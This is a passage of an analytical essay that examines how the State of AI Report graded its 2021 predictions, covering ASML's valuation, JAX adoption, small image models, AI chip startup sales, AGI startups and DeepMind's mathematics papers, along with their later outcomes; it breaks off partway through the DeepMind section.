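# The State of AI Report's 2021 predictions and how they were graded in 2022

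## The 2021 report, its eight predictions and the 2022 grades

The State of AI Report is an annual slide deck on artificial intelligence that two investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, started in 2018. Each edition reviews the past year's research, industry and politics and ends with a short list of predictions for the next twelve months. The authors grade them publicly a year later. The edition of 12 October 2021 had eight predictions. On 11 October 2022 the authors marked four "Yes" and four "No".

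In 2021 Benaich ran Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and had a doctorate in cancer research from Cambridge. Hogarth had co-founded the concert service Songkick and backed more than 100 startups as an angel investor (someone who puts their own money into young companies). Both had a financial interest in the industry they were writing about. They disclosed this near the end of *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021), where Hogarth listed holdings in four companies. One was Anthropic, then a new AI research company and the subject of one of the eight predictions. Hogarth and Benaich graded that prediction "No", so the stake did not lead to a lenient grade.

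The authors said they reviewed their old predictions "to keep us honest". *The Calls We Got Right*, a page on the State of AI Report's website, adds that anyone can narrate what has just happened in AI, but that committing to a dated forecast is harder. Hogarth was co-author until 2022. The practice has continued since then, and Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, launched the ninth edition with new predictions.

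### The eight predictions

The predictions cover finance, company news and technical research, and some of their terms need defining. Market capitalization is the value of all of a company's shares at the current price. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of cognitive work. Two of the eight predictions use the term, but the *State of AI Report* did not include it in its glossary until the 2022 edition (Hogarth and Benaich, 2022). Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns in training, and their count is a common measure of the network's size.

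A transformer is a neural network design that weighs every part of its input against every other part, a mechanism called attention. Kahn (2021), in *What's big in A.I. this year*, wrote in Fortune that transformers are good at spotting patterns in long sequences and drive language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. A recurrent network is an older design that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. Either design can serve as a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, so that a software agent can learn in the predicted environment.

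ASML is a Dutch company that makes equipment for manufacturing semiconductors. DeepMind is a London AI lab owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. GPT refers to OpenAI's language models, and Dota refers to OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2. AlphaGo is DeepMind's program for playing Go. ImageNet is a standard test in which a model labels photographs, and CoAtNet-7 held the record on it in October 2021. JAX is Google's software framework for machine learning. Papers With Code was a website that linked research papers to their code and tracked which frameworks the code used.

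| Prediction in short | What had to happen | 2022 grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transformers take over world models | Agents that learn with transformer world models, in place of recurrent ones, beat humans in large, rich games | Yes |
| 2. ASML grows to $500 billion | ASML's market capitalization reaches that figure | No |
| 3. Anthropic becomes a "third pole" of AGI research | Anthropic publishes work on a par with GPT, Dota and AlphaGo | No |
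| 4. AI chip startups consolidate | A large technology company or major chipmaker buys Graphcore, Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq or Mythic | No |
| 5. Small image models catch up | Small hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks (an older image-recognition design) equal CoAtNet-7's 90.88% on ImageNet with a tenth of its 2.44 billion parameters | Yes |
| 6. DeepMind advances the physical sciences | DeepMind releases a major research breakthrough in that field | Yes |
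| 7. JAX spreads | JAX's share of the code repositories that developers create each month rises from 1% to 5% on Papers With Code | No |
| 8. A new AGI company picks a sector | Founders start an AGI research company with significant backing and a plan for one sector, such as developer tools | Yes |

Anyone can look up ASML's value, JAX's share and the ImageNet score. Other predictions depend on the terms "major", "significant" or "on the level of", which the 2021 slide gives no way to measure. The phrase "third pole" is clearer, and Kahn took it to mean a place alongside DeepMind and OpenAI.

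### How the authors grade

Benaich and Hogarth grade their own predictions. Each grade on the scorecard, the page that reviews the previous year's list, comes with a brief justification, usually a single line. The 2022 edition lists six outside reviewers, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but describes no role for them in the grading. The current rules, on the State of AI Report website, keep the original wording of predictions as published and rule out quietly revising a verdict. The authors concede there that grading takes judgement, so they print the justification with each verdict to give readers who find them generous the evidence to disagree.

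The State of AI Report now labels its predictions as hit, partial or miss. A partial prediction had the right direction but failed a specific condition. For example, the event was the wrong size, the trend arrived through a different company, or a figure approached its threshold without crossing it. A partial counts as half a point in the accuracy figures, and the report advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

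None of the 2021 predictions got a middle grade, though Hogarth and Benaich had used one the year before. When they graded their 2020 predictions in 2021, they gave a "Sort of" to the prediction that a major corporate AI lab would shut down as its parent company changed strategy. Alibaba's lab had fizzled out in an internal restructuring, which was close to the prediction.

In October 2021, the report's scorecard gave a full "Yes" to the prediction that the chipmaker NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, although the deal was still pending. It had missed its deadline and regulators were investigating it. Kahn, writing on the day the report came out, called the authors "half-right" because nobody had yet called the deal off. He also described the prediction as one about regulators blocking the deal, which is narrower than its original wording. NVIDIA and Arm's owner,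 SoftBank, gave up on the deal in February 2022, so the prediction proved correct.

"Sort of" was still in use in 2022. On the slide right after the scorecard, under the words "better late than never", Hogarth and Benaich went back over six older predictions:

- From 2018, that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war: "Yes".
- Also from 2018, that the government of a developed country would block a US or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine learning company: "Yes", on the strength of the Arm deal.
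- From 2019, that a major AI company would substantially change how it governs itself: "Yes", because Anthropic had set itself up as a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter.
- From 2020, that Facebook would make a major breakthrough in augmented or virtual reality with 3D computer vision: "Sort of", since Facebook had released relevant software but had not applied it to either.
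- Also from 2020, that Chinese and European defence startups would together raise over $100 million within a year: "Yes", after the German company Helsing raised $100 million.
- The Arm prediction from 2020: "Yes" again, now that the deal was dead.

Some of these grades are generous even if the deadline is ignored. Anthropic was a new company that started out with an unusual structure, so it had not changed its governance. The slide lists Helsing's round as $100 million, but the prediction was for more than $100 million. The 2022 edition disclosed that Hogarth was by then an investor in both companies.

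The State of AI Report's public tally keeps the first-year grades, so the five predictions upgraded in 2022 still count as misses. The Arm prediction was already a hit. The 2020 list remains at five hits, one partial and two misses, as in the 2021 scorecard. With the later grades, it would have six hits, two partials and no misses. Across the whole record, the upgrades would raise the accuracy figure from 57% to about 64%.

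Leaving them out is right for a list of one-year forecasts. The State of AI Report describes its misses as more often wrong about timing than about direction. Its example is the 2018 prediction about the chip trade war, which was a miss in 2019, although chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. The report still counts late predictions as misses, on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

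### The record since 2018

The State of AI Report made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 that it has since graded. It counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, which comes to 57% with half credit for partials.

| List made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
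| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 45% |
| All | 33 | 13 | 23 | 57% |

The 2021 list scored 50%, the third lowest of the eight lists. It is the only list with no partials, which accounts for its entire gap from the average. Its share of full hits is slightly higher than that of the record as a whole, at 50% against 48%. The lists are short enough for one grade to matter. Changing one of the four "Yes" grades to a partial would lower the 2021 score to 44%, and changing one "No" to a partial would raise it to 56%.

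The accuracy rate also depends on how much a partially correct prediction counts. Before the 2025 list was graded, the front page of the State of AI Report tally gave 66% "with partial credit" for 59 predictions, while the accuracy page gave 59% for the same set. Counting every partial as a full hit produces the higher figure.

In a July 2026 breakdown of those 59 predictions by topic, the authors did best on what AI companies would build and sell (75% with half credit) and fairly well on research (63%). They scored 44% on hardware and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, though the last two topics had only four predictions each. The authors attributed the weakness to being too specific about transactions. Their examples include chip mergers that never closed and a valuation that ASML reached years later than they had expected, both from the 2021 list.

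The State of AI Report rejects the comparison between its 50% score and a coin toss. It argues that most of its predictions concern events that rarely happen in any given year, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition or a company crossing a particular dollar threshold. A forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen could score well and tell readers nothing. The argument is sound as far as it goes, because a coin toss is the right benchmark only for events that are as likely as not. The sale of one of five named startups within twelve months was probably less likely than that, but a major DeepMind breakthrough was a safer bet, since the lab had produced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within the previous year. The report attached no probabilities to the eight predictions, so the expected score can't be calculated from its own material.

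In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021), 31 users of the forecasting website estimated how many of the eight predictions the authors would accept. The median was 3.07, with quartiles at 2.29 and 4.04, so the four "Yes" grades were near the top of that range. Metaculus recorded the result as 3 without giving a reason. The scorecard probably did not change later, because a text copy of Hogarth and Benaich's report from 13 October 2022, two days after publication, already has four "Yes" grades. Perhaps whoever settled the question refused to count a "Yes" whose justification admits a shortfall, as two of the four do, but this is a guess.

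Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) had a median forecast of 4.01 and a result of 5. That result matches the number of "Yes" grades on the 2021 scorecard, not counting the "Sort of". Counted the same way, the 2021 list should have come to 4.

In both years, the authors gave themselves about one more "Yes" than the crowd's median. The 2020 comparison is more informative because forecasting closed on 31 December 2020, with more than nine months left, whereas users could revise their estimates for the 2021 list until the day the grades appeared. Both questions asked what the authors would judge to be true, so the authors could beat the crowd's median through lenient grading as easily as through good forecasting.

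## Predictions with a number: ASML's value, JAX's share and small image models

Three of the eight predictions named a figure, which should have left little room for lenient grading. The predictions about ASML's value, JAX's share and small image models all fell short within the year, but Hogarth and Benaich still graded the last one "Yes".

### ASML at $500 billion

ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers by projecting them onto a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths of light allow finer patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres, while ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers need the EUV machines to make the most advanced processors.

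EUV light is hard to produce and steer. A laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machine has to keep the light in a vacuum and direct it with mirrors instead of lenses. ASML and its suppliers, including the German optics company Zeiss, spent about two decades making this work in a factory. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese rivals in older kinds of lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market. Hogarth and Benaich wrote in 2021 that each EUV machine had over 100,000 parts, cost $150 million and shipped in 40 freight containers. A new competitor would have to copy the machine and find suppliers who could make the parts.

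In October 2021 ASML was worth $367 billion by the report's figures, three times its value just before the pandemic. Sales in the first half of the year had risen 45% to €8.4 billion, and 30% of that was net profit. Its customer TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, had promised to spend $100 billion over three years. Samsung, another customer, had promised $205 billion, though that included drug manufacturing.

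To reach $500 billion, ASML's value had to rise by about 36%. It had been growing much faster than that since early 2020, so the prediction allowed for a considerable slowdown. But investors already knew about the monopoly and the customers' spending plans, and the share price reflected both. They were good reasons to consider ASML valuable, but much weaker reasons to expect its shares to gain another third in a year.

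On 3 October 2022, ASML was worth about $165 billion, down 55%. Its value would have had to triple within a week to meet the target.

ASML's annual sales rose from €18.6 billion in 2021 to €21.2 billion in 2022, but investors would pay less for its future profits. Central banks were raising interest rates quickly, which makes distant profits worth less today, and investors expected demand for chips to slump after the pandemic boom. In July 2022 ASML also cut its forecast for that year's sales growth from 20% to 10%, mostly because it was shipping machines before their final tests to save time and could not book the revenue until customers had accepted them.

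The exchange rate made the result look worse. The prediction was in dollars, but ASML's main listing is in Amsterdam, and the euro fell from about $1.15 to about $0.98 over the year. In euros, the company lost about 47% of its value. That is still far from a rise of 36%, so the "No" is clearly right.

ASML first passed $500 billion on 15 January 2026, more than three years after the deadline. Marchandon (2026), in *ASML tops $500 billion market cap as TSMC results ignite semis rally*, put its value that morning at €443 billion, or $515 billion. The euro was back to about $1.16 by then, so currency explains little of the gain since 2021. The immediate cause was TSMC's announcement that it would spend $52–56 billion on plants and equipment in 2026, when analysts had expected $46 billion. ASML's shares had already risen 24% in the first half of January, according to Sterling and Vifflin (2026),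 in *ASML tops $500 billion market cap as TSMC plans to spend more*. The 36% gain since October 2021 took over four years, which is between 7% and 8% a year.

The shares kept climbing for another six months. In June, ASML was worth $674 billion, passing the European record of $650 billion that the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk had set two years earlier (James, 2026, *ASML becomes Europe's most valuable company ever*). By 20 July it was worth about $700 billion. Analysts had begun to expect it to reach a trillion dollars eventually (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch company ASML is $300bn from a trillion*).

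Chip stocks then fell, and by 21 October ASML's shares were about 20% below their July record, according to *ASML nach Kursrutsch* (2026). Sales were still rising, as in 2022. A week earlier the company had announced record quarterly sales of €11.66 billion, 55% more than a year before by the figures in EconoTimes' *ASML Reports €11.66 Billion in Q3 Net Sales* (2026). Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) described the company as unable to meet demand from AI.

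It is less certain whether ASML was still above $500 billion at the end of November. A Chinese news item of 27 November, CFi.CN's *ASML凭借AI光刻机垄断地位成欧洲最值钱公司* (2026), gave a value of €476 billion, which is about $550 billion at January's exchange rate. But the item gave no source or date for the figure, which would also fit a 20% fall from July's $700 billion, so it may have been a month old. The shares had remained under pressure since an early-October high of around €1,650, and *ASML bald dreistellig?* (2026), published on 26 November, raised the possibility in its headline that the price would soon drop to three digits. January's figures imply about 380 million shares, so a value of $500 billion corresponds to roughly €1,130 a share, and a three-digit price would put the company well below $500 billion.

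In early December, ASML also faced political risk from a US bill that could restrict its exports to China. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *Mutarea SUA care ar lovi cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa* (Jucan, 2026), which still described ASML as Europe's most valuable company.

### JAX at 5% of new repositories

JAX is a Python library for writing and training neural networks. To train a network, a program repeatedly measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each step changes θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size.

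Working out the slope ∇L by hand for millions of parameters is impossible. With JAX, a researcher writes only the code for L, and the library derives the code for ∇L, a technique called automatic differentiation. The XLA compiler then translates this code into fast instructions for the chip. JAX can also turn code written for a single example into code for a whole batch, and split the work across many chips. It is fairly easy to learn because its commands closely resemble those of NumPy, which most scientists who program in Python already know.

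In 2021, Hogarth and Benaich presented Google's JAX as a new challenger to Facebook's PyTorch and Google's older framework, TensorFlow. Their main evidence came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models. Of its 14,500 models, some of which had versions in more than one framework, 4,900 had a JAX version, against 11,500 for PyTorch and 1,200 for TensorFlow. They also pointed to JAX's growing set of add-on libraries and to Google's influence in AI research. They admitted that nobody was using JAX in commercial products yet, but expected that to change, as it had for PyTorch.

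JAX accounted for a third of all models in the Hugging Face figures, four times TensorFlow's share, but only about 1% of the repositories (project folders of code) that developers created each month on Papers With Code. The two shares can differ this much because anyone can convert a finished PyTorch model to JAX, and Hugging Face then lists a JAX version of it. A new repository on Papers With Code shows which framework a researcher chose to start a project with, a habit that is much harder to change. Researchers pick the framework that their colleagues use and that has the most existing code to borrow from. In 2021 that was PyTorch, which Hogarth and Benaich put at 60%.

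JAX's share had to grow fivefold in one year for the prediction to come true. In October 2022 it was still below 1%, so the "No" was correct. A middle grade would not have been justified either, because the share had not visibly risen. The scorecard gave no exact percentage, so it is impossible to tell whether the share had slipped slightly or the starting figure of 1% had been rounded.

Papers With Code was a particularly poor measure of JAX use because it could count only published code. By the 2021 report's own figures, only 26% of AI papers came with code, and only 17% of the papers shared most on Twitter did. Industry authors released code less often than academics did, and JAX came from Google, with many of its heaviest users working there or at DeepMind. The count also gave a student's weekend project the same weight as the code behind a large language model.

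Still, this bias seems unlikely to have hidden a success. For JAX to have reached 5% of all projects while its published share stayed under 1%, its users would have had to release their code less than a fifth as often as everyone else. However, a measure weighted by computing power might have given quite a different result.

Meta, which owned Papers With Code, closed the site in July 2025, so nobody can follow the measure there any more. By then JAX had become important for training large models, which the measure could not capture. Google used JAX to train Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, both from 2025, according to its documentation. Anthropic, Apple and Elon Musk's xAI have also built large models with it, while OpenAI and Meta have mainly relied on PyTorch. Hogarth and Benaich were therefore right that JAX was "here to stay" and that it would move from research into products. They would have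 done better to predict that a leading lab would release a major product trained with JAX than to predict what thousands of researchers would choose for their next project.

### A small image model at 90.88%

The 2021 report predicted that a small hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network would match the ImageNet record, held by Google's CoAtNet-7, with a tenth of that model's parameters, or about 244 million. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 photographs, each with one correct label out of 1,000. CoAtNet-7's top-1 accuracy was 90.88%, which means its first choice was the correct label for about 45,440 photographs.

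Convolution and attention have different strengths. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an edge or an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Both are usually true of photographs, so the network doesn't have to learn them from examples. Its weakness is that each filter covers only a small area, so it takes many layers to combine information from opposite corners of the image.

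A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and compares every patch with every other one. This lets it connect distant parts of the image immediately, but it has to learn from data that neighbouring patches tend to be related, so it needs a lot of training images. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of patches, so detailed images require much more computation.

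Hybrid models are designed to combine the benefits of convolution and attention. CoAtNet uses convolution in its early layers, where the image is still large and local detail matters most, and attention in the later ones. It also adds a learned number to each comparison in the attention layers. This number depends only on the relative position of the two patches, and it restores some of the assumptions built into convolution. MaxViT, a later Google hybrid, uses both convolution and attention in every block. To save computation, it compares patches first within small windows and then across a sparse grid covering the whole image.

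MaxViT was the only evidence that Hogarth and Benaich gave for their "Yes". It scored 89.53% with 475 million parameters, and they wrote that it had "almost matched" CoAtNet-7. The model met neither of the prediction's conditions. It was about five times smaller than CoAtNet-7 instead of ten, so it was nearly twice as large as the prediction allowed. It also scored 1.35 points lower than CoAtNet-7, which means it misclassified about 675 more photographs.

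A gap of 1.35 points is large at this level. CoAtNet-7 beat the previous record holder, a pure transformer that had scored 90.45%, by only 0.43 points. MaxViT trailed that transformer by 0.92 points, more than twice that margin.

Google researchers had already trained a better model of MaxViT's size by early 2021, months before the prediction. EfficientNet-L2, a purely convolutional network with about 480 million parameters, reached 90.2%.

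| Model | Design | Top-1 accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAtNet-7 (2021) | Hybrid | 90.88% | 2,440 million |
| What the prediction required | Hybrid | 90.88% | About 244 million |
| MaxViT (2022) | Hybrid | 89.53% | 475 million |
| EfficientNet-L2 (2021) | Convolutional | 90.2% | 480 million |
| EVA-02 (2023) | Transformer | 90.0% | 304 million |

Training data may explain part of MaxViT's shortfall. Google pretrained CoAtNet-7 on about three billion images from a private collection, and this version of MaxViT on about 300 million. But equal data wasn't a condition of the prediction, and EfficientNet-L2 had done better without the larger collection.

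By the prediction's wording, the grade should have been "No". A "Sort of" would have been defensible, because small hybrids were improving and the accuracy came fairly close. The "Yes" is hard to defend, especially since the authors graded the other two numerical predictions strictly. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, the current online scorecard, still lists the prediction as a hit, alongside the two accuracy scores that contradict it.

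Among well-known compact models, the nearest later result is probably EVA-02, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2023. It was about a quarter too large, scored 0.88 points too low, and was a transformer, not a hybrid. A small hybrid may have reached the target since then without attracting much notice. Researchers had largely moved on from ImageNet to models that handle images and text together, and the best-known public ranking of ImageNet scores disappeared when its host site, Papers With Code, shut down in 2025.

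## Predictions about companies: the sale of an AI chip startup and a new AGI company

Two of the eight predictions were about corporate events within the year. The first, that an AI chip startup would be sold, did not come true. The second was that an AGI company would launch with a plan for one sector. Hogarth and Benaich graded it "Yes" because of Adept, although that startup wanted to operate any software for any office worker.

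### The sale of an AI chip startup

Most AI models run on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia originally designed them for video games, but they suit neural networks because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. A GPU keeps most of a model's parameters in separate memory beside the processor and has to fetch them again and again, which takes time and electricity. The five startups in the prediction designed chips specifically for AI, and most of them tried to cut this traffic:

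- Graphcore, a British company, divided its chip into more than a thousand small cores, each with its own memory.
- Cerebras made one giant chip out of a whole silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips.
- SambaNova made a chip that software can rearrange for each model, so that results flow straight from one calculation to the next.
- Groq's software planned every step of a calculation in advance. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Licenses Groq AI Inference Technology in $20B Deal* gives short delays and predictable speed as the design's main strengths.
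- Mythic did its arithmetic inside the memory itself, using analogue electrical currents, mainly for low-power devices such as cameras.

The 2021 slide predicted "a wave of consolidation", with a large technology company or major chipmaker buying at least one of the five startups. One sale would not amount to a wave, but Kahn reported the prediction as the sale of one startup, which is the part that can be checked.

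Others had already made much the same prediction. In December 2019 Intel bought Habana Labs, an Israeli AI chip startup, for about $2 billion. A month later Ward-Foxton (2020), in *AI Chips*, forecast that an "acquisition-fest" would begin in 2020 because many startups had chips that were nearly ready, but it didn't. The investor Rob Toews also wrongly predicted a similar sale in his Forbes list of predictions for 2021.

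The startups were too expensive, and they had too much cash to need a buyer. Graphcore had raised $222 million at the end of 2020, at a valuation of $2.8 billion. SambaNova raised $676 million in April 2021, at a valuation of $5.1 billion, and Groq raised $300 million the same month. Cerebras raised another $250 million in November 2021, a month after the prediction, at a valuation of about $4 billion. When technology shares fell in 2022, buyers would no longer pay such prices, but the startups had enough cash to wait.

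AI chip startups also had few plausible buyers. Google and Amazon designed their own AI chips, Intel already had Habana, and AMD was completing its $49 billion purchase of the chipmaker Xilinx. Nvidia had just failed to get its purchase of Arm past regulators.

A buyer would also have acquired a product with few users. Hogarth and Benaich found in their 2022 report that AI research papers mentioned Nvidia's chips 90 times as often as those of Graphcore, Cerebras, SambaNova, Habana and the Chinese company Cambricon combined. Nvidia's data centre sales were running at $13 billion a year, more than the combined $11.9 billion valuation of Graphcore, Cerebras and SambaNova. Nvidia also had three million developers on its platform, and a buyer would have had to persuade them to adapt their software to an unfamiliar chip.

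The "No" grade was correct. Hogarth and Benaich then predicted that a high-profile chip startup would close or sell for less than half its latest valuation in the following year. That prediction also failed. Mythic nearly closed after running out of money in November 2022, but investors rescued it with $13 million the following March.

The 2023 edition made a similar prediction, that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for inference (running a trained model). It was graded a hit, although the only evidence was that OpenAI's chief executive was reportedly raising money for chips and that cloud companies were designing their own. According to a note on the State of AI Report scorecard, the 2024 edition had broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", which appears to conflict with the report's rule against editing predictions after publication. Oddly, the justification didn't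 mention the event closest to the prediction, the sale of Graphcore three months before the grading.

### What happened to the five startups

| Startup | Later events | Would they have met the 2021 wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Graphcore | SoftBank bought it in July 2024 | Yes, but 21 months late |
| Groq | Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its leaders in December 2025 | Not strictly, and 38 months late |
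| SambaNova | Intel discussed buying it, then invested in it in February 2026 | No |
| Cerebras | It listed its shares in 2026 | No |
| Mythic | It nearly closed in 2022 and raised $125 million in December 2025 | No |

Graphcore's sale is the clearest match. Its chief executive, Toon (2024), announced on 11 July in *Graphcore joins SoftBank Group to build next generation of AI compute* that the company had become a wholly owned subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank. Sources differ on whether SoftBank is a "large technology company". Silicon Republic's *SoftBank acquires UK chipmaker Graphcore to focus on AI* (2024) called it an investment firm, while SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank buys Graphcore, the British chipmaking startup, to fuel its AI ambitions* (2024) called it a technology giant. It seems fair to count it as one, since it also owned about 90% of Arm.

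The companies did not disclose the price. Shilov (2024), in *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer*, cited estimates of $400 million and $500 million, and Silicon Republic cited reports of $500–600 million. According to Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024), the price was less than the nearly $700 million investors had put in. Even the highest estimate is only about a fifth of Graphcore's 2020 valuation, so the sale would also have satisfied the gloomier prediction from 2022 if it had not come nine months after the deadline. In July 2026 the State of AI Report still described the predicted consolidation as one that "never closed".

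Groq is harder to classify. On 24 December 2025 it announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other employees moved to Nvidia. Groq stayed independent under a new chief executive and kept its cloud service running. According to ARY News' *Nvidia signs licensing deal with AI rival Groq, hires founder Jonathan Ross* (2025), CNBC had reported a $20 billion purchase of Groq's assets, but Nvidia denied that it was acquiring the company.

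The price turned out to be $17 billion, with $13 billion due at closing and $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), which cited Nvidia's annual filing. That equals about seven weeks of Nvidia's profit for the year. The price was more than twice Groq's $6.9 billion valuation three months earlier, so this was not a distress sale like Graphcore's.

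Nvidia's accounts make the deal look a lot like an acquisition. The company attributed only $2.5 billion of the price to Groq's technology and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. Under US accounting rules, goodwill arises when a company takes over a business, even without buying the legal entity, but not from an ordinary technology licence. In its accounts for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed the $3.96 billion it still owed as "accrued purchase consideration".

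The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to a New York Times story summarized in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. If a similar deal had happened before October 2022, a middle grade would have been reasonable, because Nvidia took most of what made Groq worth buying without acquiring the company.

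In December 2025 Intel was reportedly close to a more conventional acquisition, buying SambaNova for about $1.6 billion including debt, less than a third of the startup's 2021 valuation. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was also SambaNova's chairman. The talks ended without a sale, and Intel joined a $350 million funding round for SambaNova instead.

Cerebras went public instead of being sold. It first filed for a listing in 2024, but a US security review of an investor from the United Arab Emirates delayed the process. Cerebras withdrew the filing in 2025 and later tried again.

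### A new AGI company with a plan for one sector

The last of the eight predictions required a new company that did research aimed at AGI, had significant backing, and had a roadmap for a "sector vertical", such as developer tools or life science. A vertical product, such as hospital software, serves one industry or profession.

Adept introduced itself in April 2022 with $65 million from investors led by the venture capital firms Greylock and Addition. Its chief executive, David Luan, had worked at OpenAI and Google. Two of his co-founders, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, had written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer with six other people. The scorecard's description of Adept as co-founded by the transformer's authors was therefore a slight exaggeration.

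Adept met the first three conditions. It was new, it described itself as a research and product lab building general intelligence, and the $65 million it raised was a lot for a company without a product.

Adept is hard to assign to one sector because it wanted to train a model that could use any software tool or website on a person's behalf. In September 2022 it showed its first model, ACT-1, a transformer connected to a web browser. A user typed a request, and the model processed the page, chose an action such as clicking, typing or scrolling, and repeated these steps until the task was done. In the demonstrations it searched for houses, entered a customer's details in a sales database and worked in a spreadsheet.

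Adept failed the condition by the ordinary meaning of "vertical". Its selling point was that it would work for everyone, and house hunters, salespeople and accountants do not belong to one sector. The best defence of the grade is that many industries also use developer tools, the prediction's own example, but those tools at least have one kind of customer.

This matters because the sector was the only difficult part of the prediction. Anthropic and the language model company Cohere had both raised large sums in 2021, and well-known researchers were leaving the big labs to found startups. By October 2022, all but one of the researchers who introduced the transformer had left Google to do so, according to Hogarth and Benaich. Another well-funded AGI company was quite likely to appear within a year, but one focused on a single industry was much less likely, since AGI appeals to people because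 it would be useful in every industry.

None of the other obvious candidates would have rescued the "Yes":

- Inflection AI, which the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started with two partners in 2022, raised $225 million that May. It had more than three times Adept's money, but it wanted to build a personal assistant for the general public.
- Keen Technologies, the AGI company of the video game programmer John Carmack, raised $20 million in August 2022 and had no sector at all.
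- Conjecture, a London startup, raised millions from investors including the founders of GitHub and Stripe. Hogarth and Benaich called it the first well-funded startup devoted purely to AGI alignment, which means making such systems act as people intend. That is a research problem, not an industry.
- Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet launched in November 2021, had a real sector in drug discovery. But it was applying AI to biology, not trying to build AGI.

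The right grade for Adept would have been "Sort of".

Better examples soon followed. Magic, which wants to reach AGI by building an AI software engineer, announced a $23 million round in February 2023, four months after the deadline. Poolside, which has a similar plan, started later that year. Both chose developer tools, the first sector Hogarth and Benaich suggested, so the idea behind the prediction was sound.

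Vaswani and Parmar soon left Adept to start another company, Essential AI. Adept raised a further $350 million in March 2023, at a valuation of at least $1 billion, but it was competing with labs that could spend far more on training models. In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan, several other co-founders and much of the staff, and licensed Adept's technology. Adept continued as a smaller company.

Microsoft had made a similar arrangement with Inflection three months earlier, and Nvidia did the same with Groq the following year. Luan ran a new Amazon research lab in San Francisco. In March 2025 the lab released Nova Act, a model that carries out tasks in a web browser, much as ACT-1 had done.

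## Predictions about research: DeepMind, Anthropic and agents that play games

The last three predictions were about research, and grading them required judging how important or complete a result was. Hogarth and Benaich gave a "Yes" for DeepMind's work in the physical sciences, a "No" for Anthropic's publications and a "Yes" for agents that learn in transformer world models. The third grade is too generous. The first two are justified, although the scorecard left out the best evidence for the DeepMind grade.

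### A DeepMind breakthrough in the physical sciences

Hogarth and Benaich justified this "Yes" with "Three (!) DeepMind papers in mathematics and material science".

The first paper appeared in Nature in December 2021 and described a way for mathematicians to look for patterns with machine learning. They start with a hunch that two properties of an object are related. They generate many examples by computer and train a neural network to predict one property from the other. If its predictions are much better than chance, the two properties are probably related, and the mathematicians check which inputs affected the predictions most.

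Two Oxford mathematicians, Marc Lackenby and András Juhász, tried this on knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. The network predicted a knot's signature, a whole number from algebra, using measurements of the geometry of the space around the knot. Three of the measurements did most of the work, and the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the slope. They guessed that the slope was always close to twice the signature, found counterexamples to their first version, and then proved a corrected one:

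|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, vol(K) is the volume of the space around it, and c is a constant. When that space contains a very short loop, inj(K) is small and the slope can be further from twice the signature.

The other result concerned a 40-year-old conjecture that certain polynomials in representation theory, the study of symmetry, depend only on the shape of an associated graph. With the network's help, Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney found a formula for calculating the polynomials from the graph. The formula worked in more than three million cases, but nobody had proved that it always works. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued soon afterwards that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough for the knot result.

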